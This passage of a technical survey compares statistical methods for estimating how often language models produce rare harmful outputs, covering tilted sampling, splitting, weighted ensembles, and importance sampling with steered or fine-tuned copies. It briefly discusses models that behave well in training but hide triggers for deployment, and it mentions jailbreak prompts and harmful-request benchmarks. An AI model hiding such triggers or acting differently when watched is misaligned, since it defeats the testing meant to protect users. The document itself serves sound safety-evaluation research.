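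But even a tilt of 1.0 is weak for this score, because averaging over ten positions dilutes a change at any one of them. If a text makes the token ten million times more likely at one position, a tilt of 1.0 makes that text only about five times more likely. The tilts raised the share of samples containing "mere" by a factor of 1.7 and the share containing "atten" by a factor of 5.8. If the share containing "iminary" also rose by a factor of 5.8, it would appear about once in 128,000 samples on average, so finding none is unsurprising.

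Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every event, whereas Dorman and colleagues say that finding good tilts will probably take experimentation in each case. Yang and colleagues' budget was also about a sixtieth of the number of outputs in Dorman and colleagues' main experiment, and their comparison covers only five events. The comparison shows that the method can fail below about 10⁻⁵ with a modest budget and untuned tilts. Stronger tilts might have done better, but they make chains more likely to get stuck.

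A different kernel might help more. Dorman and colleagues propose having a fine-tuned model, or the same model with a jailbreak prompt, write the new endings so that the chain proposes rare outputs more often. They also suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, which would let a chain change an early token and keep what follows. They tried none of these, and each would require the tested model's token probabilities.

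### Tilting the prompts

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton tilted the prompts instead of the answers. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each model and kind of prompt, they selected up to 256 tokens that had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ of being the model's top choice for the next token on a random prompt. They calculated these reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random prompts, while each method they tested could use only about 65,000 calls to the model.

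Their *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* draws prompts from a distribution proportional to

d(x) × exp(M(x)/T),

where d(x) is the ordinary probability of prompt x and M(x) is the chosen token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. This is a tilted distribution with the logit as the score and λ = 1/T. At each step, the chain picks a position in the prompt and uses the gradient of the logit to propose a replacement token. The idea comes from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

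The method uses one temperature, with no ladder of tilts. The normalising constant therefore has to come from the same samples, and the estimate simplifies to

(sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over hits) / (sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over all samples).

The denominator depends heavily on prompts with low logits, which are common under d but rare in the tilted sample. If the chain misses them, the estimate comes out too high. MBAR avoids this problem when the pool includes ordinary samples. But Wu and Hilton report that most of their error came from other steps.

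They compared this method with three others:

- *Independent token gradient importance sampling* also tilts the prompts, but adjusts each position separately.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* looks for no examples of the event. It splits the model's final internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real samples then give more than four billion artificial ones.
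- *Gaussian logit difference* fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the largest logit.

The table gives the average loss of each method after calibration with the reference values. The loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
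|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Metropolis–Hastings method did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which the independent version can't represent. The improvement is still modest. Its loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate 3.8 times too low, compared with 5.3 times too low for the constant guess's loss of 2.62. Results also varied widely by prompt type. On the four-layer model, the Metropolis–Hastings loss was 0.55 for prompts that set up a word pattern, but 2.30 for strings of capitalised programming terms, where the constant guess scored 2.49.

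### Triggers that leave no trail

All these tilted methods have to find examples of the event before they can estimate its probability. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes estimation at least as hard as searching for inputs that cause the behaviour. For example, suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular ten-token password. If nine correct tokens produce the same score as none, the chain can find the whole password only by chance, however closely spaced the tilts are.

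Wu and Hilton are partly motivated by the possibility of a model that behaves well in training but looks for clues that it has been deployed. Such a model might respond to a clue that no search would find.

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They propose using a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of a rare output, without finding an input that produces it. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a particular number is computationally infeasible, but the outputs behave as if random, so the probability of any given number is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

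The same reasoning could apply to a neural network. Suppose a model misbehaves only when twenty unrelated internal features are all active, and each is active for half of all prompts. A few hundred prompts would be enough to measure each rate roughly, and multiplying the rates gives about one in a million, without anyone having to find a prompt that activates all twenty. But this estimate could be badly wrong if the features tend to occur together.

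Quadratic logit decomposition is an early attempt at this kind of estimate, and its main weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent. In the ideal case, where they are independent and contribute equally to the event, the number of samples needed falls from about 1/p(H) to 1/√p(H). When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance sampling methods. They conclude that more samples can't fix the error because it comes from treating the two parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu have since used quadratic logit decomposition as a baseline for a splitting method that works on activations.

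So far, methods that search for examples have done better on events that a search can find. For events that a search can't find, the argument for using the model's internals is strong, but it rests on theoretical cases like SHA-256. Yang and colleagues used a limited version of the idea in practice when they computed their reference values, reading a token's probability from the model instead of waiting for the token to appear. When the event required three tokens, the first two had to appear before an output could contribute to the estimate. With about half a million outputs, the relative standard error for the rarest such events rose to between 7% and 9%, even though these events were hundreds of times more common than the rarest single tokens. A judge's verdict on a whole answer usually can't be broken down into token probabilities like this.

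## Do splitting methods do better at reaching rare outputs?

Splitting methods keep a population of samples, copy the ones that come closer to the rare event and drop the others. They reach rare outputs far more often than plain sampling does, but the gain in precision has been much smaller. In a test on toxic children's stories, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, and several other methods needed more samples than plain sampling.

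### Choosing the levels during the run

The nested events described earlier turn a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, but this only works if the levels are close enough together for samples to get from one to the next. Adaptive versions use the current samples to place each level. Au and Beck introduced such a method in 2001, called *subset simulation*, for estimating the probability of engineering failures. Cérou and Guyader developed a similar method, *adaptive multilevel splitting*. A typical run goes as follows.

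1. Draw N outputs from the tested model and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the outputs below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move the copies apart with a transition kernel that rejects any output below the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the next level would pass the threshold for harm, then count the fraction of outputs that are harmful.

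The estimate is the final fraction multiplied by 0.1 once for each level passed. The table shows the relative error for a harm probability of one in a million, with 6,000 draws in total and perfect kernels.

| Chance of passing each level | Levels | Samples per level | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20 | 300 | 26% |
| 1/10 | 6 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 1/100 | 3 | 2,000 | 39% |
| One in a million (counting) | 1 | 6,000 | 1,300% |

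The error hardly changes as the fraction of samples kept varies between 1/2 and 1/10, so the fraction needs no careful tuning. Parulekar and Liu cite a result by Cérou and colleagues that the idealised adaptive method is unbiased, even though it uses the same samples to place a level and to estimate the chance of passing it.

The rule in step 2 can fail with real scores. Suppose a judge gives every refusal a score of 0, and 99.9% of outputs are refusals. The threshold for the top 10% is then 0, so every output passes and the level never rises.

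*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to prompts rather than outputs, and Parulekar and Liu apply it to a model's internal activations.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu study Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the model's top choice. They vary the 512 numbers that the last layer produces, which the model then converts into logits, instead of changing the prompts token by token. Their score is the chosen token's logit minus the largest other logit, so the token becomes the top choice when the score reaches zero. This score varies continuously, and computing it requires only the last step of the model.

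Each run starts with 2,000 activations from real prompts. At each level it keeps the top 40%, so reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. It then copies the activations it kept and moves every activation 900 times. The moves use a gradient to stay near typical activations, while the rising levels push the population towards the event.

Computing valid moves for the kernel requires knowing how probable each activation is, and nobody has a formula for that. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit an approximate distribution, or *prior*. They rescale the activations to make the coordinates uncorrelated, then treat each one as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve does. In their tuning tests, a bell curve typically had about five times the loss of the Student-t.

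The estimate is therefore a probability under the fitted prior, and errors in the prior multiply from level to level. If the prior made every conditional probability 20% too low, the product over 20 levels would be too low by a factor of almost 90. Some activations the sampler visits may also correspond to no prompt.

Repeated runs suggest that the prior is the main problem. With perfect moves, 2,000 samples and 23 levels would give a relative error of about 13%. Actual runs on the same token came close to this, typically agreeing to within a factor of 1.3. But the error varied much more from one token to another, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. More samples would not reduce this variation. Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates, which were most common for hexadecimal strings, to the tails of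 the prior. The kernel seems to have mixed well enough, since scores became nearly independent within tens of moves.

They compared splitting with Wu and Hilton's methods on models with one, two and four layers. The loss in the table is about the same for an overestimate as for an underestimate by the same factor.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 |
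| Independent token gradient | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Activation splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

These are large errors. An estimate wrong by a factor of about 110 would have a loss of 17, and one wrong by a factor of about 1,300 would have a loss of 67. But a few very bad estimates can dominate the averages. On the two-layer model, most of splitting's loss comes from hexadecimal strings. Without them, its average would be 19, against 52 for quadratic logit decomposition.

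The ranking differs from Wu and Hilton's, in which the Metropolis–Hastings method did best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the reference values, which raises estimates of zero to more plausible values. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, and both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

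Quadratic logit decomposition usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates are closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. When Parulekar and Liu used a loss that penalises underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting at all three model sizes. An underestimate is usually the worse mistake in a safety test, so this result counts against splitting in its current form.

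Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as quadratic logit decomposition. On the two-layer model, the same amount of compute would be enough to run roughly 8 million ordinary prompts, based on the reported compute use of the token-gradient method and its budget of about 65,000 model calls. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵, that many prompts would give about 80 hits and a relative error of 11%, so counting would be better. At 10⁻⁹, they would almost certainly give none. Parulekar and Liu likewise find that splitting's advantage over quadratic logit decomposition is concentrated among the rarest tokens, where the reference values are least reliable.

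### Predicting harm from an unfinished output

When the event is a harmful answer, splitting can work on prefixes. The tested model extends each prefix by one or more tokens, and the algorithm copies the promising prefixes and drops others. The algorithm doesn't rewrite finished text, so it doesn't need a kernel that might fail to mix. But if it drops every prefix that leads to a particular kind of harm, it can't recover them.

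*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024, uses a learned *twist function* ψ to identify promising prefixes. The function gives each prefix a number, ideally proportional to the probability that the finished output will be harmful. If the tested model writes the tokens, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Add one token to each prefix.
2. Give each prefix the weight ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix), starting from ψ = 1 for the empty prefix.
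3. Record the average weight, then resample the prefixes in proportion to their weights.
4. At the last token, replace ψ(new prefix) with the judge's verdict, 1 or 0.

The product of the average weights estimates p(H). Each prediction appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so the predictions cancel, and a poor twist function makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

In the twenty-token example, where ten or more bad tokens count as harm, the ideal twist function can be calculated exactly. A bad first token raises the probability of harm from 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and a good one lowers it to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. A prefix with a bad first token therefore gets about nine times as many copies, on average, as a prefix with a good one. Resampling raises the share of the population that starts with a bad token from 10% to about 51%, which is the same as the share among harmful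 outputs.

The twist function can also guide the choice of tokens. Zhao and colleagues multiply the tested model's next-token probabilities by ψ and renormalise them, so that tokens that seem likely to lead to a harmful output are sampled more often. With the ideal twist function, every output would be harmful and a single run would give p(H) exactly.

But learning a twist function requires examples of harmful outputs, which are scarce. In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) ease this problem by repeatedly retraining the model on its own guided outputs, which makes the target outputs progressively more likely.

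Levels can also help with the shortage. One could learn a twist function for a mild event that occurs often, use it to collect examples of a more serious event, and then learn the next twist function from those examples. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) combines levels with twists. The tests of twisted sampling described below do not include this version.

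Yang and colleagues tried a version that needs no training. It samples short continuations from each prefix and scores them by the probability of the chosen token at each step. On ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. They take this as a sign that a method has to preserve different routes to the event as well as steer towards it. Resampling that follows the score too closely fills the population with copies of a few prefixes, and the event may follow from other prefixes that were dropped.

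### Weighted ensemble sampling

*Weighted ensemble sampling* protects against this by reserving part of the population for each kind of prefix. Huber and Kim developed it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues applied it to language models in October 2026. It needs no training, and the tested model generates every token.

The method starts with N empty prefixes, each with a weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints it does the following.

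1. Let the tested model extend every prefix to the checkpoint.
2. Sort the prefixes into groups that seem to have similar prospects of ending in harm.
3. Give each group an equal share of the N places, whatever its total weight.
4. Fill a group's places by drawing from its prefixes in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.

When the outputs are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones.

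Suppose there are 1,000 prefixes, of which 990 look ordinary and 10 look promising. The promising group has a total weight of 0.01. After step 4, each group has 500 prefixes, and each promising prefix has a weight of 0.01/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If one promising prefix in a thousand leads to a harmful output and ordinary ones never do, then p(H) is 10⁻⁵. The 1,000 outputs would contain an average of 0.01 harmful ones without the regrouping and 0.5 with it, which is 50 times as many.

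The example also shows how a bad grouping could distort the estimate. The ordinary prefixes now have a weight of about 0.002 each. If one of them turned harmful, it would add 0.002 to the estimate, 200 times the harm probability in the example.

Even then the estimate would be unbiased (correct on average), because the expected total weight of a prefix's copies in step 4 equals the prefix's previous weight, and the tested model writes all the continuations. This holds however the groups are formed and the places are divided, provided each occupied group gets at least one place. Liu and colleagues prove this and derive the variance for large N, which is smallest when prefixes in the same group have similar chances of ending in harm.

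### Toxic stories

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The event was a 20-token continuation that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. For one prompt, about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in her living room, they reported results from 40 runs of each method, with 14,336 samples per run. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the altered-model method of Angell and colleagues used 10,240 of these for training.

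The table includes two versions of weighted ensemble sampling, one that groups prefixes by toxicity score alone and one that groups them first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity score. The gain is the number of samples that counting would need for the same precision, divided by the number used. Liu and colleagues report the gain only for their own method. The other gains and the whole row for counting follow from the same formula.

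| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that return zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Altered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.2 |

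In every row, the standard deviation is larger than the average estimate, so a single run gives little more than the rough order of magnitude of the harm probability. Only the last method in the table is more precise than counting. The choice of grouping determines whether the gain is 0.4 or 2.2.

The data are too noisy to show that Liu and colleagues' best versions outperform both competitors, although they also conclude this by comparing the averages with a reference value. Even averaged over 40 runs, the best method in the table has a standard error of about a quarter of its estimate, and the other methods' standard errors are larger. The reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million, so its relative error is 28%. All the averages are consistent with the reference value and with one another.

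The splitting methods are much better than counting at finding toxic stories. Counting would return zero in 84% of runs, and when it did find a toxic story, the estimate would be at least 5.6 times too high. The best weighted ensemble version returned zero in about 3% of runs. About 77% of its final stories were toxic, which is useful for seeing what the rare outputs look like.

But those roughly 11,000 toxic stories are not independent. Many share the same early tokens because they descend from a few prefixes that the method copied repeatedly. Their effective sample size, calculated from the weights in the usual way, is about 750, which would suggest a relative error below 4%, but the actual variation between runs was about 155%.

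### Harmful requests

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on larger models, using requests from StrongREJECT. This time each run had only 1,024 samples, and the two competing methods used 768 of them for training. The table gives averages over five runs for Llama-3.1-8B, with the spread between runs. The last column gives the spread expected from counting with 1,024 samples.

| Request | Reference | Twisted | Altered model | Weighted ensemble | Spread of counting |
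|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18 ± 0.54% | 1.79 ± 0.63% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | ± 0.50% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 0.79 ± 0.42% | 2.13 ± 0.72% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | ± 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57 ± 0.13% | 0.31 ± 0.07% | ± 0.16% |

Weighted ensemble sampling came closest to the reference value for all three requests, and it took less time than the other two methods because it has nothing to train. But these events are not very rare. A plain sample of 1,024 outputs would contain about 27 harmful answers to the disinformation request and 39 to the harassment request, and counting them would be about as precise as the weighted ensemble. The weighted ensemble had a clearly smaller spread only for the illegal goods request, where a plain sample would contain two or three harmful answers. Five runs give only a rough measure of spread.

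The small budget also puts the trained methods at a disadvantage. Twisted sampling had 768 outputs to learn from, and for the illegal-goods request an ordinary sample of that size would contain about two harmful answers. Twisted sampling then found none in any of its five runs. The experiment shows that weighted ensemble sampling works on a modern chat model with little preparation, but it does not test any method at probabilities near one in a million.

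### Changing the definition of harm afterwards

Weighted ensemble sampling also lets a developer reuse saved outputs when the judge changes. The outputs all come from the tested model, and their weights don't depend on the final verdict. The developer can relabel the outputs under a new definition of harm and add up the weights of those now labeled harmful, and the estimate is still unbiased.

An altered model trained for a narrow event may rarely produce the outputs that a wider definition adds. Liu and colleagues tested this with a story about a rhinoceros by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. All the methods were close to the reference at the original threshold, but at the lower one, twisted sampling and the altered model gave estimates about 60% too low. Weighted ensemble estimates that used the model's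 activations for grouping stayed within about 2% of the reference.

The estimates are low because the samples miss some of the toxic stories. Weighted ensemble sampling keeps some less promising prefixes throughout the run, so its final population still includes milder toxic stories. If the developer relabels the saved outputs under a new definition, the resulting estimate is unbiased only if they chose that definition without looking at those outputs.

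## Can sampling from an altered model replace the bridge?

If an altered model produces harmful outputs often and in roughly the same proportions as the tested model, each output can be corrected with one importance weight, without passing through intermediate distributions. This approach has given useful estimates of probabilities near one in a billion, but those were probabilities of particular tokens appearing. In a benchmark of other altered models, most were too far from the tested model for a single step to work.

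### A steered copy of the tested model

Angell and colleagues build their altered model by *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activations in a fixed direction, by an adjustable amount, during text generation. Stronger steering makes harmful outputs more common, but it also moves the altered model further from the tested model, which makes the weights more uneven.

Two more settings bring the altered model closer to the tested one. The first mixes their next-token probabilities, giving the tested model a share α. The second switches to the tested model after a fixed number t of tokens. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they cancel from the weight.

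Together these settings limit how much bad steering can worsen the estimate. The tested model's probability for a token is at most 1/α times the mixed probability, so no weight can exceed (1/α)ᵗ. With α = 0.75 and a handover after 16 tokens, the largest possible weight is about 100, and the variance of the estimate is at most about 100 times that of counting with the same number of outputs. Without the handover, the limit on the weight for a 200-token output would be about 10²⁵, which is too large to be useful.

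Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the *cross-entropy method*, a standard tool in rare-event simulation. They sample outputs from many random combinations of settings and keep the harmful ones, each with its importance weight w(y). They then give every candidate combination φ the score

Σ w(y) log q_φ(y), summed over the harmful outputs,

and pick the highest. The weighted outputs stand in for draws from the ideal proposal, so the score favours the candidate that makes typical harmful outputs of the tested model most probable. Scoring an existing output takes one pass through the model, so candidates need no new samples. A kind of harm that none of the combinations produced has no influence on the choice, however. For each tested model, the researchers made this choice on a tenth of the requests and used the winner for all 313.

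With 1,000 outputs per request, most estimates agreed with counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

The evidence is weakest at the low-probability end of the range. When the true probability is 10⁻⁴, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains one harmful output on average, and the comparison leaves out every request whose sample contains none. The rates measured for the remaining requests average about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the reference values are too high. The method also estimated a harm probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which is too low to confirm by counting harmful outputs in any feasible sample.

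They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts) on ordinary questions. For each trait they put 20 leading questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted only if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

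The 10- to 20-fold saving counts only the final samples, not the work of building and choosing the altered model. That work matters less when one altered model serves hundreds of requests. The method also needs access to the tested model's weights.

### Why frequent harm is not enough

The variance formula of Yang and colleagues, which separates scarce harmful outputs from uneven weights, follows from a short calculation. Let r be the altered model's harm probability, q(H). Let p_H and q_H be the two models restricted to their harmful outputs. The weight of a harmful output is then

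w(y) = [p(H)/r] × v(y), where v(y) = p_H(y)/q_H(y).

Over the altered model's harmful outputs, v averages 1. Call its variance D. A single draw contributes w(y) if it is harmful, which happens with probability r, and 0 otherwise. The average square of the contribution is therefore

r × [p(H)/r]² × (1 + D) = p(H)² (1 + D)/r.

Subtracting the squared mean, p(H)², and dividing by N p(H)² gives the relative variance for N draws:

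(1/N) × [(1 + D)/r − 1] = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Once a tenth of the outputs are harmful, their scarcity adds only 9 to the bracket, and 900 draws would give a relative error of 10% if D were zero. Beyond that point, the error depends mainly on D, which is about 100 in the two-output example with poor coverage. Even if the altered model always produced A or B, in the same bad proportions, the relative error of 1,000 draws would fall only from 63% to 32%.

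D is also hard to measure, because it appears to be zero in every run that misses B.

### Training the altered model

Yang and colleagues train their altered model instead of steering it. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, adds a small set of trainable weights to the model being tested. Training directly on the yes-or-no verdict would fail because almost every early output gets a no, so they guide the training with a *surrogate*, a graded signal calculated from the model's own token probabilities. When the event being tested for is the appearance of a chosen token, the surrogate is the same average log-probability they used as the score in their test of tilted sampling.

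The surrogate only guides the search, and the final estimate still uses the exact verdict. However, a surrogate that also rewards harmless outputs wastes some samples, while one that neglects a kind of harmful output makes that kind very unlikely to be sampled and gives it a very large weight when it is. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the surrogate on a condition that the event requires. For example, if the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could reward the deletion command alone.

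Each training step draws 128 outputs from the current altered model and adjusts the weights to increase

surrogate − λ × penalty.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the altered model's next-token probabilities from the tested model's, summed over all positions. It uses the probabilities of every possible next token, so it works even when no output in the batch is harmful.

This divergence can be measured in two directions. The *forward* KL averages log [p_H(y)/q_H(y)] over the tested model's harmful outputs, and is large when the altered model gives too little probability to some of them. The *reverse* KL averages log [q_H(y)/p_H(y)] over the altered model's harmful outputs, and is large when many of them are outputs that the tested model would almost never produce. In the two-output example, the forward KL is 1.07 and the reverse KL is 0.22.

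Yang and colleagues penalise the reverse KL between the whole models because samples from the altered model give a reliable estimate of it. In the example, even a run without B would give a reverse KL of about 0.22, but this is small for an altered model that has almost lost a fifth of the harm probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty discourages concentration but cannot recover a kind of output that the surrogate neglects.

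During training, the strength λ rises when the effective sample size is below a target and falls when it is above. While fewer than 10% of outputs show the event, Yang and colleagues compute the effective sample size from the weights of the whole batch, with a target of 0.5%. After that, they use only the weights of outputs with the event, with a target of 10%. They treat the effective sample size only as rough feedback. After 300 steps, they freeze the altered model and estimate the probability from fresh outputs, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

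### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Of these events, 246 required a single token to appear in the output, ten required three tokens to appear, and 63 required a simple profanity classifier to score the text above a threshold.

Their main measure of accuracy is the 95th percentile of the error, in orders of magnitude, over repeated runs. A value of 1 means 95% of runs come within a factor of ten. By the rule of three, counting needs about 3/p(H) outputs to reach that value. The table gives the number of outputs needed on GPT-2 Small. The last column compares computing time, including training.

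| Event | Probability | Counting | Altered model | Speed-up over counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 10-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token, in 50-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three very common tokens in any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |

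For the 50-token outputs, the whole procedure took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, but counting would have taken 25 days. The average speed-up for single tokens in this range stayed above 800-fold at all three output lengths, even when the researchers tightened the standard to a factor of about three.

The gain grows as the event gets rarer because counting requires more outputs, while training time stays fixed. For ten-token outputs on GPT-2, training takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. That many outputs are enough to meet the factor-of-ten standard for any event with a probability above about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so training an altered model for such an event would waste time.

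Events that require several tokens were harder to estimate. When three tokens can appear in any order, the altered model has to cover all six orders. Estimation was also harder on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, it took about 1,400 outputs on Gemma-2 and 349 on GPT-2.

With 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude over the 60 rarest GPT-2 events, which had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, so about one run in twenty was wrong by more than a factor of 15. This error is large, but counting would need tens of millions of outputs or more to do much better.

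It is also wider than the training targets suggest. An effective sample size of 10% corresponds to D = 9. If the event then appears in 30% of outputs, the variance formula predicts a relative error of about 50% for 128 outputs, so errors of a factor of 15 should be very unusual. The true D is probably often much larger than the training batches indicate.

The surrogate is the main reason for caution about harmful outputs. For single tokens it is almost a direct measure of the event, but nobody has shown that an equally good surrogate exists for a judge's verdict on a whole answer. Yang and colleagues tested mismatch on a small scale by using a model trained to produce the word "connect" for related events. The error rose when the event allowed other words instead or required additional words. They did not compare their method with that of Angell and colleagues, which needs examples of the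 behaviour to start.

### Extrapolating from models in between

Importance sampling uses only the altered model and the tested model, but blends of the two can also be informative. Researchers have used such blends to study how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests. At each token, they mixed its logits with those of a copy that rarely refuses. They measured the compliance rate of blends that complied often, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extended the line to estimate the tested model's rate. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, described earlier, extends a similar line using the slope at a single blend.

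The test used requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, that had drawn no compliant answers in 100 attempts. The task was to predict which of them would draw at least one in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as counting did, while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling.

This result concerns the ranking of requests, so the score would be the same even if every estimated rate were ten times too low. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew every output directly from the altered copy, without the mixing and handover that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

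Extrapolation can fail badly when the two models produce different kinds of harmful output. Suppose the event is insulting the user. The tested model produces "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered model produces "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. In blends close to the altered model, almost all the insults are therefore "numbskull". Extrapolating from those blends to the tested model gives a rate of about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

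Importance sampling has the same weakness here. If the mixture draws equally from the two models, "buffoon" appears about five times in a million outputs. A run of a few thousand outputs will almost certainly miss it and give the same low answer. Mixing keeps the weight of "buffoon" small but doesn't make the word easier to find.

One proposed remedy is to cap how much the altered model can raise the probability of any token, so that no single token dominates the others. If the cap is a factor of two, 17 tokens could still raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 13%. The developers of the extrapolation method liked the idea, but saw it as a way to choose a distribution for importance sampling. Capping the increase does not show that the straight line holds when the models fail differently.

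### How close do altered models get?

Researchers usually don't know how close an altered model is to the tested one, because measuring this requires a large sample of the tested model's own rare outputs. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected such samples for *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark from the research organisation Transluce. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, or one billion responses in total. They used simple text rules to label every response for seven behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character.

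The researchers chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and held back 250 true examples for each. Each method had to build an altered model that showed the behaviour in at least 10% of its outputs. They measured the KL divergence in both directions, capping each example's contribution to the forward KL at 50 so that one missed example could not make it infinite.

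The methods that need little compute, such as steering or writing a special system prompt, stopped improving after about 100,000 *inferences*, each using roughly as much compute as generating one response. Fine-tuning the model on true examples matched them after about a million inferences and kept improving. Several more elaborate training methods, including the learned twist functions of Zhao and colleagues, did no better than this fine-tuning with the same compute, apart from one small and uncertain exception. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method was faithful while using little compute.

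One task shows how large the differences are. The prompt asks what "get sandbagged" means, and the event, a response containing a particular swear word, has a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The last column uses a rule Xun and colleagues cite, that importance sampling needs about exp(forward KL)/q(H) draws.

| Altered model | Inferences to build | Share with the event | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Draws needed |
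|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on true examples | 3.7 million | 18% | 3.1 | 4.3 | about 120 |
| Best system prompt, by one selection rule | 19,000 | 28% | 25.1 | 25.2 | about 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Steered | 33,000 | 20% | 50 (at the cap) | 47.3 | over 10²² |

All three altered models produce the swear word in at least about a fifth of their outputs, so this share is a poor guide to whether the weights will be usable. The steered model mostly produced gibberish that contained the word. Even plain counting would take far less computation than an estimate from the prompted model, since it finds an example about once in 18,000 responses.

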